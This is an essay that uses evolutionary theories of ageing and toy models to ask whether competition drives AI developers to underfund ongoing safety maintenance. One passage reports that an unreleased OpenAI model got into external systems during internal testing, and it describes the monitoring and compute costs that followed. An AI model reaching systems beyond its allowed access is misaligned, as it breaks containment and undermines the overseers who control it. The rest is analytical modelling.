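# Competitive selection and underinvestment in AI safety maintenance

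## The question, and how selection weighs early and late payoffs

Companies that develop advanced AI systems compete for customers, investment, computing power and staff. Each company has one budget to pay for both competing and the ongoing work needed to keep its released systems from doing harm. If the fastest-growing developers win, will the industry chronically underfund that safety work?

Biologists have a well-developed theory about a similar problem. An animal can spend energy on repairing its body or on producing offspring, and mammals, at least, repair themselves too little to avoid senescence, the decline in survival or reproduction with age. The usual explanation is that natural selection (change in a population because some variants survive or multiply more than others) gives late events less weight than early ones. In *The evolution of ageing*, Mc Auley (2024) reviews the three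 classic theories of ageing and finds that all three rest on this idea. One of them, the disposable soma theory, explicitly treats repair as competing for limited energy. Companies differ from animals, but the biology is useful, mainly because biologists have worked out, after much debate, which conditions the conclusion needs.

### What counts as safety maintenance

Safety maintenance, or upkeep, is the recurring work that keeps an AI system and its developer's safeguards effective after the developer builds them. Staff monitor the deployed model for misuse and malfunction, rerun safety tests after each update, patch filters when users find a way around them, and investigate incidents. Maintenance also includes retaining experienced safety staff, because the other work depends on them.

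Safety maintenance has to be repeated because developers retrain their models, attackers learn, and customers use systems in ways nobody tested. The US standards institute NIST (2026) published the results of three workshops and a literature review on monitoring AI systems after release. Much of the material consisted of gaps, barriers and open questions, with repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. Since people in the field are still working out how to monitor these systems, claims of underinvestment probably have no agreed level of monitoring to measure against.

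Safety research that ends in a finding is a one-off expense, unlike maintenance. If a team develops a new way to detect deception in a model, the method stays available even if the team disbands. A single test before release is also a one-off, and its result describes the model as it was that day. The same test becomes maintenance when the developer runs it after every update. A developer can do plenty of research and one-off testing and still let maintenance lapse.

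Developers' documents describe both sorts of work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers containment during research, close monitoring of internal model use by staff, protection against misuse after release, and incident response. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company also commits to formally reviewing that framework at least once every 12 months and updating it when a model's capabilities change materially. Most of this work is upkeep in the sense used here, and most of it costs money every month.

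### Four premises

The case for expecting neglect has four premises:

1. Upkeep competes with growth for resources, where growth means whatever expands a developer's capability, revenue or market share.
2. The payoff from upkeep comes late, or goes to people other than the developer that pays for it.
3. Developers differ in how much upkeep they do.
4. Developers that do less of it gain ground on those that do more.

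At least one good figure is available for the resources that safety monitoring uses. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had got into external systems during internal testing, the company widened its monitoring of training runs and of Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI said the monitoring used "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports. (Inference compute is the processor time that a trained model uses when it runs.) Aminu Abdullahi, in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), described this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which overstates it. Monitoring adds about 20 units of compute for every 100 units monitored, so it takes about a sixth of the combined total, and unmonitored work adds nothing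 to it. Monitoring is still an ongoing demand on resources, because processors that are monitoring one model cannot train another at the same time.

Upkeep can take time as well as processors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the company's latest models while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. But upkeep may take less away from growth than the premise suggests. Some growth work carried on elsewhere when OpenAI moved Astra into higher-security environments. The processors allotted to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% within a week, while the allotment to other classes rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

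The premise about payoffs combines two distinct ideas, delay and externalities. Evolutionary theory deals with delay, in that a benefit counts for less when it arrives late. An externality is an effect on people outside a transaction. A developer that prevents harm to strangers bears the cost while the strangers get the benefit, which would reduce spending even at a company that valued late benefits as much as early ones. The theory of ageing has little to add about externalities.

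Competition can select among developers only if they differ. An enforceable law that held every developer to the same level of upkeep would remove the advantage of spending less on it. Of the four claims, the claim that careless developers gain ground is perhaps the most open to challenge, because a safeguard that fails early and in public may lose its developer customers within weeks. For populations of organisms, biology has an exact answer to how early a failure must come to matter, and the explanation starts with laboratory glassware.

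### Medawar's test tubes

Peter Medawar, a British biologist, set out the reasoning in *An Unsolved Problem of Biology*, a lecture published in 1952 and later reprinted in *The Uniqueness of the Individual*. He began with a population that does not age, to avoid a circular argument he found in the nineteenth-century work of August Weismann. Weismann had argued that selection removes old animals because they are worn out and take the place of sound ones, which assumes the wearing out he had set out to explain.

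Suppose a laboratory owns 1,000 test tubes. Each month 10% of them break at random, regardless of age, and the laboratory replaces them. After some years the mix of ages becomes stable, with 100 tubes less than a month old, 90 between one and two months, 81 between two and three, and so on. Older tubes are scarcer only because they have had more months in which to break.

Now suppose the tubes reproduce at 10% a month, so the steward is no longer needed. Tubes of every age have the same expected number of future offspring, but older age groups contribute less because they contain fewer tubes. About 31 tubes are between 11 and 12 months old, compared with 81 between two and three months, so the older group produces well under half as many offspring.

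Medawar then adds a hereditary defect that makes each tube fall to pieces at a set age. A defect that strikes at five years hardly matters, because fewer than one tube in 500 lasts that long. At one year, which a little over a quarter of the tubes reach, the damage is serious, though by then a tube has had about 72% of its expected offspring. At one month, the defect is catastrophic. Selection therefore acts only weakly against defects that appear late, and mutation can keep adding them. Medawar thought this fitted what is seen in nature, where trappers hardly ever catch a visibly senile mammal. Zoologists' evidence that mammals age comes mostly from pets and zoo animals, which are sheltered from what would otherwise have killed them.

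In his last step, Medawar let the defect bring a benefit. One population of tubes never ages and reproduces at 10% a month, while a rival population reproduces at 11% but its members burst at the age of two years. Medawar said that the simplest calculations favour the rival, and they do, by a thin margin. Only 8% of tubes live to two years, so bursting at that age still leaves a tube with 92% of the offspring it could otherwise expect. Multiplying 0.92 by 1.10 for the higher birth rate gives 1.012 offspring per tube, against exactly 1 for the tubes that never age. If the tubes burst at one year instead, the result is 0.79, and the short-lived population shrinks. Genes that bring an early benefit and a late harm later became the basis of a separate theory.

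### Hamilton's weight

Medawar argued largely in words. Rose, Rauser and colleagues (2007), in *Hamilton's Forces of Natural Selection After Forty Years*, trace the idea back through J. B. S. Haldane to R. A. Fisher in 1930, and credit the first explicit mathematical treatment to William Hamilton, an evolutionary biologist, in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection* (1966). Hamilton's weight for reproduction at age *x* is

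*w*(*x*) = *l*(*x*) × e^(−*rx*)

where *l*(*x*) is the probability of surviving from birth to age *x*, and *r* is the rate at which the population grows. The survival term is Medawar's point, since a tube that has broken cannot reproduce. The exponential term is about dilution. In a population that doubles every year, a newborn that would be one among 1,000 this year would be one among 2,000 if its parent waited until next year, and its descendants would make up half as large a share of every later generation.

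A companion formula covers survival, which is what bodily repair mostly affects. The value of surviving age *x* is the sum of e^(−*ry*) *l*(*y*) *m*(*y*) over all later ages *y*, where *m*(*y*) is the number of births at age *y* and each birth has the same weight as before. This sum stays at its maximum until reproduction begins, falls throughout reproductive life, and reaches zero when reproduction ends.

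Here is the weight on reproduction for Medawar's tubes, with two variations on his population.

| Age in months | 10% break monthly, numbers steady | 10% break monthly, numbers grow 5% a month | None break, numbers grow 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 24 | 0.080 | 0.025 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 0.0018 | 0.0001 | 0.054 |

The unbreakable tubes all live for ever, but a birth at five years still counts for only about a twentieth of a birth at the start, because population growth alone makes late births count for less. Wensink, Caswell and Baudisch (2016), in *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age Does Not Drive the Evolution of Senescence*, made this their main objection to the popular version of the theory, in which late life matters little because few live to see it.

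They also showed that the level of a background hazard, a risk of death that an organism's own upkeep does not change, has no effect on Hamilton's weight if the hazard falls equally on all ages. Raising it lowers survival, but it lowers the population's growth rate by exactly the same amount, and the two changes cancel. In the table's middle case, for example, if breakage stops and the tubes' birth rate stays the same, their numbers grow by almost 17% a month instead of 5%, but the weights at 12, 24 and 60 months do not change.

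In an earlier version, *'Extrinsic mortality' does not drive the evolution of senescence* (2015), the same three biologists concluded that Medawar had misread his own example, and that births, not breakage, reduce the share of old tubes. That seems too harsh, because Medawar's steward buys only as many tubes as break. If breakage fell to 5% a month, the steward would buy 50 new tubes a month instead of 100, the stock would grow older, and the weight at 24 months would rise from 0.08 to 0.29. The hazard matters a great deal in this example because the steward limits purchases, the equivalent of births, to keep the total at 1,000. The disagreement is therefore about what stops a population from growing.

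### Growth rate and lifetime output

Biologists use two measures of success. The growth rate, *r*, is the rate at which a variant multiplies. As with compound interest, early offspring count for more because they start having offspring of their own sooner. *r* is the value at which e^(−*rx*) *l*(*x*) *m*(*x*), summed over all ages, equals 1, where *l*(*x*) is the chance of surviving to age *x* and *m*(*x*) is the expected number of offspring at that age. Lifetime output, *R*0, is the expected total number of offspring over a life, or the sum of *l*(*x*) *m*(*x*) over all ages. It weights reproduction at each age only by the chance of surviving to that age.

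Whether growth rate or lifetime output predicts the winner depends on how crowding affects births and deaths. Dańko, Burger and colleagues (2018) give the conditions in *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*. Growth rate predicts the winner in a population that is expanding without constraint, and also in one where crowding raises the death rate equally at every age. Lifetime output predicts the winner in a full population with a stable mix of ages, where crowding cuts births or stops the young from establishing themselves. When crowding kills both young and old but not equally, the winning strategy lies between the one that maximises growth rate and the one that maximises lifetime output.

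de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023), in *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, show how far the measures can diverge with an invented bat and an invented mouse. Each has five young whenever it breeds. A bat has a 60% chance of surviving to its first breeding season and the same chance of surviving from there to a second; for a mouse the chance is 20% each time. How much would each species gain from a sturdier body that can breed twice instead of once?

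The bat's expected lifetime number of young rises by 60%, from 3 to 4.8, while the mouse's rises by 20%, from 1 to 1.2. But both gain the same 17% in growth rate. Bats survive so well that, when nothing limits them, their numbers multiply three times as fast as the mice's, so a second litter is worth correspondingly less. De Vries and colleagues compare this to investing in a growing economy, where a late investor loses more the faster the economy grows. Once crowding stops growth by making reproduction harder for everyone, that penalty disappears and the bat does benefit more than the mouse from a durable body.

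The same arithmetic applies to a developer deciding whether to pay for a safeguard. If total market revenue doubles every year, a benefit of fixed size that arrives in three years is worth an eighth of the same benefit today, and less if the developer might go out of business before then. If the market has stopped growing because new customers are hard to find, only the risk of going out of business reduces the value of the later benefit.

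## How much repair selection favours: the disposable soma model

Hamilton's formulas give the value of surviving to a later age, but they leave out what the necessary repairs cost in offspring. Thomas Kirkwood, a British biologist, brought that cost into the theory of ageing in 1977. According to his disposable soma theory, selection favours spending too little on bodily repair to prevent ageing, because the resources yield more in reproduction. (The soma is all of the body except the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm.)

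### From copying errors to budgets

Kirkwood's original version was about how accurately cells copy DNA and build proteins. Cells can catch more of their mistakes by checking for them, but checking takes energy and time. Kirkwood also drew on the error catastrophe hypothesis, in which faulty molecules help to make more faulty molecules and the damage grows exponentially with age.

Eggs and sperm come from a separate line of cells, the germ line, which has to stay accurate because its errors pass to every later generation. Errors in other cells, such as skin cells, are lost when the body dies. Kirkwood reasoned that selection would therefore keep the germ line accurate but let the rest of the body spend less energy on preventing errors. *A unified framework for evolutionary genetic and physiological theories of aging* (Lemaître, Moorad and colleagues, 2024) quotes his description of ageing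 as "an energy-saving strategy of reduced error regulation in somatic cells". He wrote that keeping body cells accurate enough to prevent ageing might be "a luxury our genes do better to forego".

During the 1980s Kirkwood and his co-workers turned this into a more general theory about how animals divide limited resources. The new version did not specify a particular molecule and no longer relied on the division between germ line and body. Maintenance now included everything from repairing DNA to replacing skin cells, and the resources an animal used for it were unavailable for growth or reproduction. Lemaître and colleagues regard this trade-off as the distinctive part of the theory, because damage can also build up for reasons unrelated to limited resources.

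They also point out that the theory does not need genes that switch on late in life. A gene may direct the same share of food to repair at every age. If that share is low, the animal grows or breeds faster straight away, while the damage takes years to show. A company that trimmed its monitoring by a constant amount every year could produce the same pattern, saving money at once while missed faults piled up.

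The argument assumes that resources are limited, which is true even for a well-fed animal, because it could use any energy it spends on repair to produce more young. A stronger assumption is that the budget is fixed. *A life history model of somatic damage associated with resource acquisition* instead lets food intake vary, with higher intake bringing a higher risk of damage. Under the best strategy in this model, the death rate still rises with age, but the cause can be rising intake instead of poor repair. A fixed budget is also a simplification for AI developers, who can raise more money as well as divide up what they have.

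### Why the best body wears out

Suppose an animal could have ten young a year if it spent nothing on repair, and could avoid ageing altogether by spending half its budget on repair, which would leave it five young a year. With a background hazard of death of 0.1 a year, the animal that doesn't age lives ten years on average and can expect 50 young. A rival that spends only 30% on repair has seven young a year but wears out and dies at 15, an age only 22% of animals would outlive even without ageing. The rival lives 7.8 years on average and can expect 54 young, so selection favours it in a full population, where lifetime output decides the winner.

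In a safer place, with a hazard of 0.02, the unageing animal lives 50 years on average and has 250 young, against 91 for the rival that dies at 15. But a rival that cut repair by less could still beat it. Suppose an animal could cut repair from 50% to 49% and its body would not fail until age 200. It would have more young each year, and fewer than 2% of animals would live long enough to lose anything by the cut, so the expected number of young would rise very slightly, to 250.3.

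Kowald and Kirkwood (2016) report in *Can aging be programmed?* that mathematical models of the disposable soma theory always put the best level of repair below the level that would prevent ageing. In their worked example, selection settles on an average lifespan of 8.68 units of time. An animal that invested more in repair would live longer, but the loss in births would outweigh the benefit of a longer life, so selection would bring the lifespan back down.

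Kowald and Kirkwood argued against the idea that ageing is programmed, meaning that some genes exist to make the body decline. They examined a series of such proposals, reran several as computer simulations, and found that none held up. Lifespan can be limited without such genes, as a by-product of putting resources into something else. By the same reasoning, an industry's safeguards could decay without any manager wanting them to.

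The same review reports that field studies have found ageing in wild populations of a wide range of species, although Medawar had believed that wild animals seldom live long enough to age. Kowald and Kirkwood add that some wild animals must always have lived long enough to suffer from ageing, because selection could not otherwise have produced the body's elaborate repair systems.

How far repair falls short also depends on how much repair a body needs. Wensink, van Heemst and colleagues (2012), in *The maintenance gap*, describe ageing as the result of a gap between the upkeep a body requires and the upkeep it gets. Selection can widen this gap by favouring bodies that require more upkeep. A large brain, for example, takes a lot of energy to maintain, but it helps an animal find food and avoid danger. If a demanding organ brings enough early benefit, selection can favour a body that would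 age even if it devoted all its resources to repair.

Wensink and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, with only suggestive evidence. Bigger animals tend to live longer in the wild, where size protects them, but die younger in laboratories and homes, where the resources needed to maintain a big body may matter more. The idea applies easily to AI developers, because each new product or capability adds something to monitor and patch. A developer could spend a constant share of its budget on upkeep and still fall further behind on it.

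### A toy model

A small model shows how the best share of resources to spend on repair depends on the environment. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real species or company.

An organism spends a share *s* of its budget on upkeep and the rest on reproduction. It has *b*(1 − *s*) offspring a year, where *b* is the number it would have if it spent nothing on upkeep. Its death rate is *μ* + *c*/*s*, where *μ* is the background hazard. Upkeep reduces the second term, *c*/*s*, and a larger *c* makes neglecting upkeep more deadly. Doubling upkeep halves this term, and an organism that spent nothing on upkeep would die at once.

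In this model, the death rate stays the same throughout life, so the organisms do not age. The only trade-off is between living longer and having more offspring each year.

Suppose first that the population is full and that crowding limits births. The average life is 1 divided by the death rate, which makes lifetime output

*R*0 = *b*(1 − *s*) / (*μ* + *c*/*s*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero gives

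*μs*² + 2*cs* − *c* = 0

The birth rate *b* does not affect the best share for repair, because it multiplies every strategy's output equally. With *c* at 0.02, the best share is 50% when the background hazard *μ* is close to zero, 29% when *μ* is 0.1 and 16% when *μ* is 0.5. A higher background hazard makes repair less worthwhile, since a well-maintained organism is still likely to die of something else.

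Even with no background hazard, the best share to spend on upkeep is only half. An organism that spent 90% would live 45 years on average instead of 25, but it would have a fifth as many offspring each year. The exact figure of 50% depends on the assumption that hazard falls in proportion to 1/*s*.

Now suppose that the population is expanding with nothing to stop it. The growth rate is births minus deaths:

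*r* = *b*(1 − *s*) − *μ* − *c*/*s*

This is highest when *s* = √(*c*/*b*). The best share depends on the birth rate but not on the background hazard, which also dropped out of Hamilton's weights. With *c* at 0.02 again, raising *b* from 1 to 4 cuts the best share from 14% to 7%. When organisms can multiply quickly, each unit of budget spent on upkeep reduces growth by more.

The penalty for excess upkeep also compounds. With *b* at 1, a variant that spends 29% on upkeep grows more slowly than one that spends 14%, and if the two start in equal numbers, it is less than half as numerous after ten years. In a full population with *μ* at 0.1, 29% is the best share, but missing it matters less, since organisms that spend 20% or 40% lose only about 5% of their lifetime output.

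The two formulas are closely related. Crowding that limits births lowers the effective value of *b* until births only just replace deaths. If *b* starts at 1 and *μ* is 0.1, crowding has to lower *b* to 0.24, and the best share for repair is √(0.02/0.24), or 29%, the same answer as before. If *μ* is 0.5, more organisms die of other causes, so crowding has to lower *b* only to 0.74, and the best share is 16%. A higher background hazard reduces repair in a full population because it reduces crowding, which leaves more room to reproduce.

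Crowding might instead kill organisms, adding the same risk of death for all. The extra deaths then drop out of the calculation, as background hazard does, even though the population has stopped growing. The table gives the best share of the budget for upkeep in each situation, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.02.

| What limits the population | *μ* near 0 | *μ* = 0.1 | *μ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it expands | 14% | 14% | 14% |
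| Crowding cuts everyone's births | 50% | 29% | 16% |
| Crowding raises everyone's death rate equally | 14% | 14% | 14% |

### The dispute over Williams's prediction

The evolutionary biologist George Williams (1957) predicted that species with higher adult death rates would age faster, but later biologists took the prediction to be about background hazard in general. The prediction is appealing because a body that could last for twenty years seems a waste if a predator will probably eat the animal next year.

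Hamilton's formulas do not support that reading, because a hazard that is the same at every age cancels out of them. In *Does Increased Mortality Favor the Evolution of More Rapid Senescence?* (1993), the ecologist Peter Abrams distinguished crowding that reduces fertility from crowding that reduces survival, and crowding that affects all ages equally from crowding that affects some more than others. Depending on the type of crowding, extra mortality could speed up the evolution of ageing, slow it down or have no effect.

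The argument nevertheless returned a quarter of a century later. Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown (2019), in *Evolutionary ecology of senescence and a reassessment of Williams' 'extrinsic mortality' hypothesis*, wrote that formal theory shows the popular version of the prediction is wrong. They thought it had survived because it offers an intuitive explanation for patterns biologists see in nature. They urged researchers to study how each cause of death affects different ages.

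In a 2020 reply, Troy Day and Abrams worked out how extra background hazard changes the best strategy under different kinds of crowding. They concluded that Williams's prediction is likely to hold whenever crowding prevents births or makes it harder for young animals to survive and find a place. Moorad and his co-authors answered that biologists should count the total effect of a change in mortality, including any resulting relief from crowding. Jack da Silva defended Williams in *Williams' Intuition about Extrinsic Mortality Was Correct*. *Williams' Intuition about Extrinsic Mortality Is Irrelevant* was a reply to da Silva.

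De Vries and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain what divides the two sides. A researcher keeps populations of flies and regularly kills some adults in half of them. The survivors there have more room and food, so fewer die of other causes, and the total death rate is the same as in the undisturbed populations. After many generations, ageing has not changed either. This could mean that background hazard does not affect the evolution of ageing, or that the experiment failed because it never raised the total death rate. De Vries and colleagues see merit in both interpretations.

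The disagreement is therefore partly about words. Moorad and his co-authors want to measure the effect of the hazard after crowding has responded to it, while Day and Abrams study how that response differs between populations. Neither side disputes that a uniform hazard cancels out when crowding affects survival equally at all ages. Predicting upkeep requires knowing which kind of crowding a population experiences, and the label "extrinsic mortality" does not help identify it.

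A model with an explicit repair budget gives the same pattern as the toy model. Dańko, Burger and Kozłowski (2017), in *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories*, simulated animals that devote a constant share of their resources to repair. The rest goes into growth until maturity and breeding afterwards. For each kind of crowding, they looked for the combination of repair share and age at maturity that no rival strategy could displace at each of three levels of background hazard.

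When crowding reduced fertility, a higher hazard led to less repair and earlier maturity. When crowding reduced survival equally at all ages, the hazard had no effect, because fewer deaths from crowding exactly offset any deaths it added. When crowding reduced the resources that every animal could gather, a higher hazard again led to less repair, but the animals matured later, because less crowding left more food and made it worthwhile to grow bigger before breeding. When crowding fell most heavily on old animals, a higher hazard led to slightly more repair, the reverse of what Williams predicted.

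### Ten ways to stop a population growing

De Vries and colleagues explored the reversal more fully by modelling competition between two types of animal. One type never ages, while the other has more young but a death rate that rises exponentially with age. For each level of background hazard, they calculated how many young the unageing type needed to win. If that number rises with the hazard, a higher hazard favours the type that ages, as Williams predicted.

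They ran the contest under ten forms of population regulation. In nine of them, crowding reduced the survival of all ages, the survival of adults only, or births. Each of these effects could begin abruptly once the population passed a limit, occur at random with a probability that rose with the population, or increase smoothly as the population grew. In the abrupt versions, exceeding the limit killed 90% of the animals if the effect applied to all ages, and cancelled breeding for that year if it applied to births. The tenth form was territorial, and young animals could join the population only when an adult died and left a vacancy.

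| What crowding reduces | Forms tested | Effect of a higher background hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Survival at all ages equally | 3 | None |
| Survival of adults only | 3 | Helps the type that does not age |
| Births, or young animals' chance of joining the population | 4 | Helps the type that ages |

The direction of the result depended entirely on whom the crowding harmed, not on the timing. When crowding reduces births but doesn't harm adults, a durable body can go on being useful for as long as the background hazard allows. That time is shorter in a dangerous place than in a safe one, so a durable body is worth less there.

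The reversal occurs because a higher background hazard relieves the crowding that kills old animals. When few animals die of other causes, the population builds up and crowding kills the old ones, so few live long enough to benefit from a durable body. If more animals of all ages die of other causes, the population stays sparser and crowding kills fewer of the old. Their prospects improve relative to those of younger animals, which makes a durable body more valuable. De Vries and colleagues admit it is awkward that, in these cases, a type that supposedly never ages still becomes more vulnerable to crowding as it gets older.

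Dańko and colleagues think that crowding in nature usually affects births or young animals, which would make Williams right more often than not. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the broad support for Williams's pattern across species may be indirect evidence of this. That inference is reasonable, but it uses the pattern to work out the type of crowding, so the same data cannot also test the theory. Field studies of ageing seldom measure how crowding affects births and deaths, and experiments on the question have produced conflicting results.

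### Growing markets and saturated ones

For a company, the closest equivalent of births is business growth, and the closest equivalent of death is bankruptcy or displacement by a rival. On that reading, the toy model suggests that the pressure to cut upkeep comes from the opportunity to grow in a fast-growing market and from the risk of displacement in a saturated one.

The model also implies that, in a freely expanding population, a risky industry and a safe one would select for the same share of resources spent on upkeep, provided the risk did not depend on upkeep and the opportunities for growth were equal. This casts doubt on the argument that AI developers will neglect upkeep because any of them might be overtaken next year.

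But the background hazard cancels out completely only if the population grows faster whenever more of its members survive. A market may not grow this way, because customer demand can set its growth rate, *g*, regardless of which developers survive. In that case, new business loses value at rate *g*, and the best share comes from the equation for a full population, with the risk of displacement, *μ*, replaced by *μ* + *g*. With *c* still at 0.02, the best shares are as follows.

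| Market growth | Displacement risk *μ* = 0.1 | Displacement risk *μ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 16% |
| 10% a year | 23% | 15% |
| Doubles every year | 14% | 11% |

In a market with no growth, raising the displacement risk from 0.1 to 0.5 nearly halves the best share. In a market that doubles every year, the same increase lowers the best share by only three percentage points, because growth has already caused most of the reduction. The percentages are invented, but the ordering does not depend on the value of *c*.

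Upkeep will not necessarily recover once a market matures. As with animals, the outcome depends on how competition limits developers. If saturation mainly makes new business harder to win, a secure developer gains from lasting longer, and the best share of resources to spend on upkeep rises. If saturation brings a price war that ruins developers at random, however well they maintain their systems, the market can stop growing while the best share stays as low as it was during the boom. If saturation were hardest on established developers and spared newcomers, the calculations for adult animals suggest that a higher background hazard could favour more upkeep. That case seems less likely for companies, since established ones usually have more money to survive on, though a firm with old products and high fixed costs might fit it.

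Repeated crashes would also delay any recovery. Dańko and colleagues (2018) describe populations that collapse, regrow from a few survivors and collapse again. These populations spend most of their time growing, so growth rate remains the better measure of success, and selection favours reproducing early. Even among strategies with equal lifetime output, a fall in numbers favours the shorter-lived ones. An AI market with repeated booms and busts could keep rewarding fast growth in the same way, even if its average size hardly changed over several decades.

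All of these results take *c*, the deadliness of neglect, as given, and it may be the most important number in the model. If *c* rose from 0.02 to 0.1, the best share in a saturated market with a displacement risk of 0.1 would rise from 29% to 41%. In a freely expanding population with *b* at 1, it would rise from 14% to 32%. De Vries and colleagues note that in nature too, a more dangerous environment can select for slower ageing when the hazard falls more heavily on frail or ageing animals.

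For a developer, *c* would be high if customers left soon after a safeguard failed, or if a serious incident could close the company. It would be low if failures went unnoticed, or if they damaged the reputation of careful and careless developers alike. Harm to outsiders does not count towards *c* unless someone makes the developer pay for it.

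## Choices that pay early and cost late: antagonistic pleiotropy

In the disposable soma theory, bodies fail because reproduction takes resources that repair could have used. Late harm can also arise without any shortage of resources, when a gene that helps early in life does damage later. Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy, and Williams (1957) built a theory of ageing on it in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*.

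### Williams's argument

Williams thought it was a mistake to compare ageing to machines wearing out, because a living body constantly replaces its own material. Human teeth do wear down like tools, but he considered their ageing to be the body's failure to grow new ones. An animal that can build itself from an egg should be able to do the easier job of maintaining itself.

He illustrated his explanation with an invented gene that helps bones harden while an animal is growing but hardens the arteries later in life. Nearly every carrier gets the stronger bones, but only those that live long enough suffer from the hardened arteries, so the gene can spread even if the late harm is greater than the early benefit.

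Williams also put this into a formula. Each effect of a gene has a size, *m*, and touches a share, *p*, of the reproduction that its carrier could expect at birth. The gene's overall effect on success is

*W* = (1 + *m*₁*p*₁)(1 + *m*₂*p*₂) …

with one bracket for each effect and a negative *m* for harm. The gene spreads if *W* is greater than 1. When an effect changes survival, *p* covers all the reproduction that would have followed. Like the value of survival in Hamilton's later formula, this share starts to fall at maturity, so Williams expected ageing to start then, long before anyone would call the animal old. He pointed to athletic records, which show men already declining in their thirties.

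Selection never favours the late harm, so if the bone gene became common, selection would also favour any other gene that protected the arteries from it. But selection for that protection would weaken as the harm shrank, and Williams doubted that the protection would ever be complete.

In mutation accumulation, the theory that grew out of Medawar's lecture, the mutations cause late harm with no early benefit and so spread only by chance, whereas in Williams's theory selection favours the gene. Williams's theory also doesn't depend on limited resources for repair, as the disposable soma theory does, because the bone gene takes nothing from repair. Extra repair might slow the damage to the arteries, but the direct remedy would be to switch the gene off once the bones have grown.

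The theories also differ on how similar ageing should be across species. *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* (Austad and Hoffman, 2018) points out that if ageing came from random mutations, each lineage would have its own defects. Under antagonistic pleiotropy, species should age in similar ways if only a few biological processes can help early and harm late. In the same way, carelessness might leave each AI developer with its own faults, while a design choice with tempting early benefits could give many developers the same fault.

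### A worked example

Suppose a population is full and crowding limits births, so the variant with the highest lifetime output spreads. Each animal produces one unit of output each year from year 1 until it dies. A new variant increases output by 5% in years 1 to 3 and reduces it by 15% from year 10 on.

If 80% of animals survive each year, a newborn has a 0.8 chance of being alive in year 1, 0.64 in year 2 and 0.512 in year 3. These add up to 1.952 units of expected output, so a 5% increase adds 0.098. Expected output from year 10 on is 0.537 units, so a 15% decrease removes 0.081. The gain exceeds the loss, so the variant spreads. At 90% survival, many more animals reach year 10, so the loss exceeds the gain.

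| Yearly survival | Share of output in years 1–3 | Share of output from year 10 on | Gain | Loss | Change in lifetime output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 49% | 13% | 0.098 | 0.081 | +0.4% |
| 90% | 27% | 39% | 0.12 | 0.52 | −4.5% |

The gain and the loss balance at a survival rate of 81.3%, so at 80% the variant only just spreads. Once every animal has lost 15% of its late output, a second variant with the same percentage effects removes less, so it can spread at survival rates up to 82.6%. Williams called ageing a self-aggravating process for this reason.

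Population growth also favors the variant, because Hamilton's weights then discount the late loss. At 90% survival, the variant would spread if the population grew by more than about 11% a year. If the population doubled every year, the gain would be about 400 times the loss.

### Long-lived worms in competition

Some of the clearest genetic tests use the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. A mutation in its *age-1* gene lengthens average life by 40% at 20°C and by 65% at 25°C, according to *A mutation in the age-1 gene in Caenorhabditis elegans lengthens life* (1988). If Williams was right, a mutation like this should do some harm early in life, because otherwise it would probably have spread in the wild.

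Walker, McColl and colleagues (2000), in *Evolution of lifespan in C. elegans*, found that long-lived mutant worms were at a disadvantage when put through cycles of starvation, which may resemble conditions in the wild. As Austad and Hoffman describe the results, neither mutant nor normal worms had an advantage when they competed with plenty of food, but the mutants quickly died out when food came only at intervals.

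In *Stressful environments can indirectly select for increased longevity*, Savory, Benton and colleagues (2014) repeated the contest and added heat. They started each population with two normal worms and two mutants and followed it for 24 days, or up to nine generations. Some populations had unlimited food and others limited food. Within each group, some stayed at 20°C while others spent three separate days at 27°C or 30°C. To track the mutation, they took about 50 eggs from each population at intervals and raised them at 27°C, at which mutant larvae stop developing but normal ones grow up.

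At a steady 20°C, the mutation stayed about as common when food was unlimited and declined when food was limited, which agrees with the earlier experiment. When the worms had unlimited food but spent some days at 30°C, the mutation became more common, because the mutants resist heat better. With limited food, it declined despite the hot days. The early disadvantage of a long life therefore depends on the hardships a population faces, and a test in comfortable conditions can miss it entirely.

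The timing of reproduction matters too. Mutations that weaken another worm gene, *daf-2*, double lifespan and reduce the number of offspring by only 18–23%, but the reduction comes early in life. Austad and Hoffman report that when these mutants competed with normal worms, they died out within four generations, even with constant food.

Not every long-lived mutant has such a disadvantage. Among yeast strains that live longer because they lack a single gene, 65% do worse than normal yeast in direct competition, but about a third do not.

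Experimenters can sometimes separate the early benefit from the later harm as well. *Multigenerational downregulation of insulin/IGF‐1 signaling in adulthood improves lineage survival* reports an experiment that silenced *daf-2* only in adult worms, in every generation of 400 lines. Earlier work had found that this lengthened life without reducing the number or quality of offspring, but inherited damage might have taken generations to appear. Over 40 generations, fewer of the treated lines died out than untreated ones. The gene seems to be useful while a worm is developing and harmful afterwards, so turning it down in adulthood avoids the trade-off.

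### Early births and later deaths in humans

Long and Zhang (2023), in *Evidence for the role of selection for reproductively advantageous alleles*, looked for the same pattern in UK Biobank, a health database of about half a million volunteers. They studied 276,406 unrelated participants of British ancestry and 583 genetic variants associated with reproductive traits, including age at first birth and age at menopause. They used death records to estimate how each variant affected the chance of surviving from age 40 to 76.

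Of the 583 variants, 123 had a significant effect on survival. In 98 of these, the version that favoured reproduction lowered survival, and in the other 25 it raised survival. As a control, Long and Zhang drew 100 sets of random variants, which on average contained 13 with effects in one direction and 12 in the other. The trade-off is therefore common among variants that affect both reproduction and survival, but nearly four-fifths of the reproductive variants had no detectable effect on survival.

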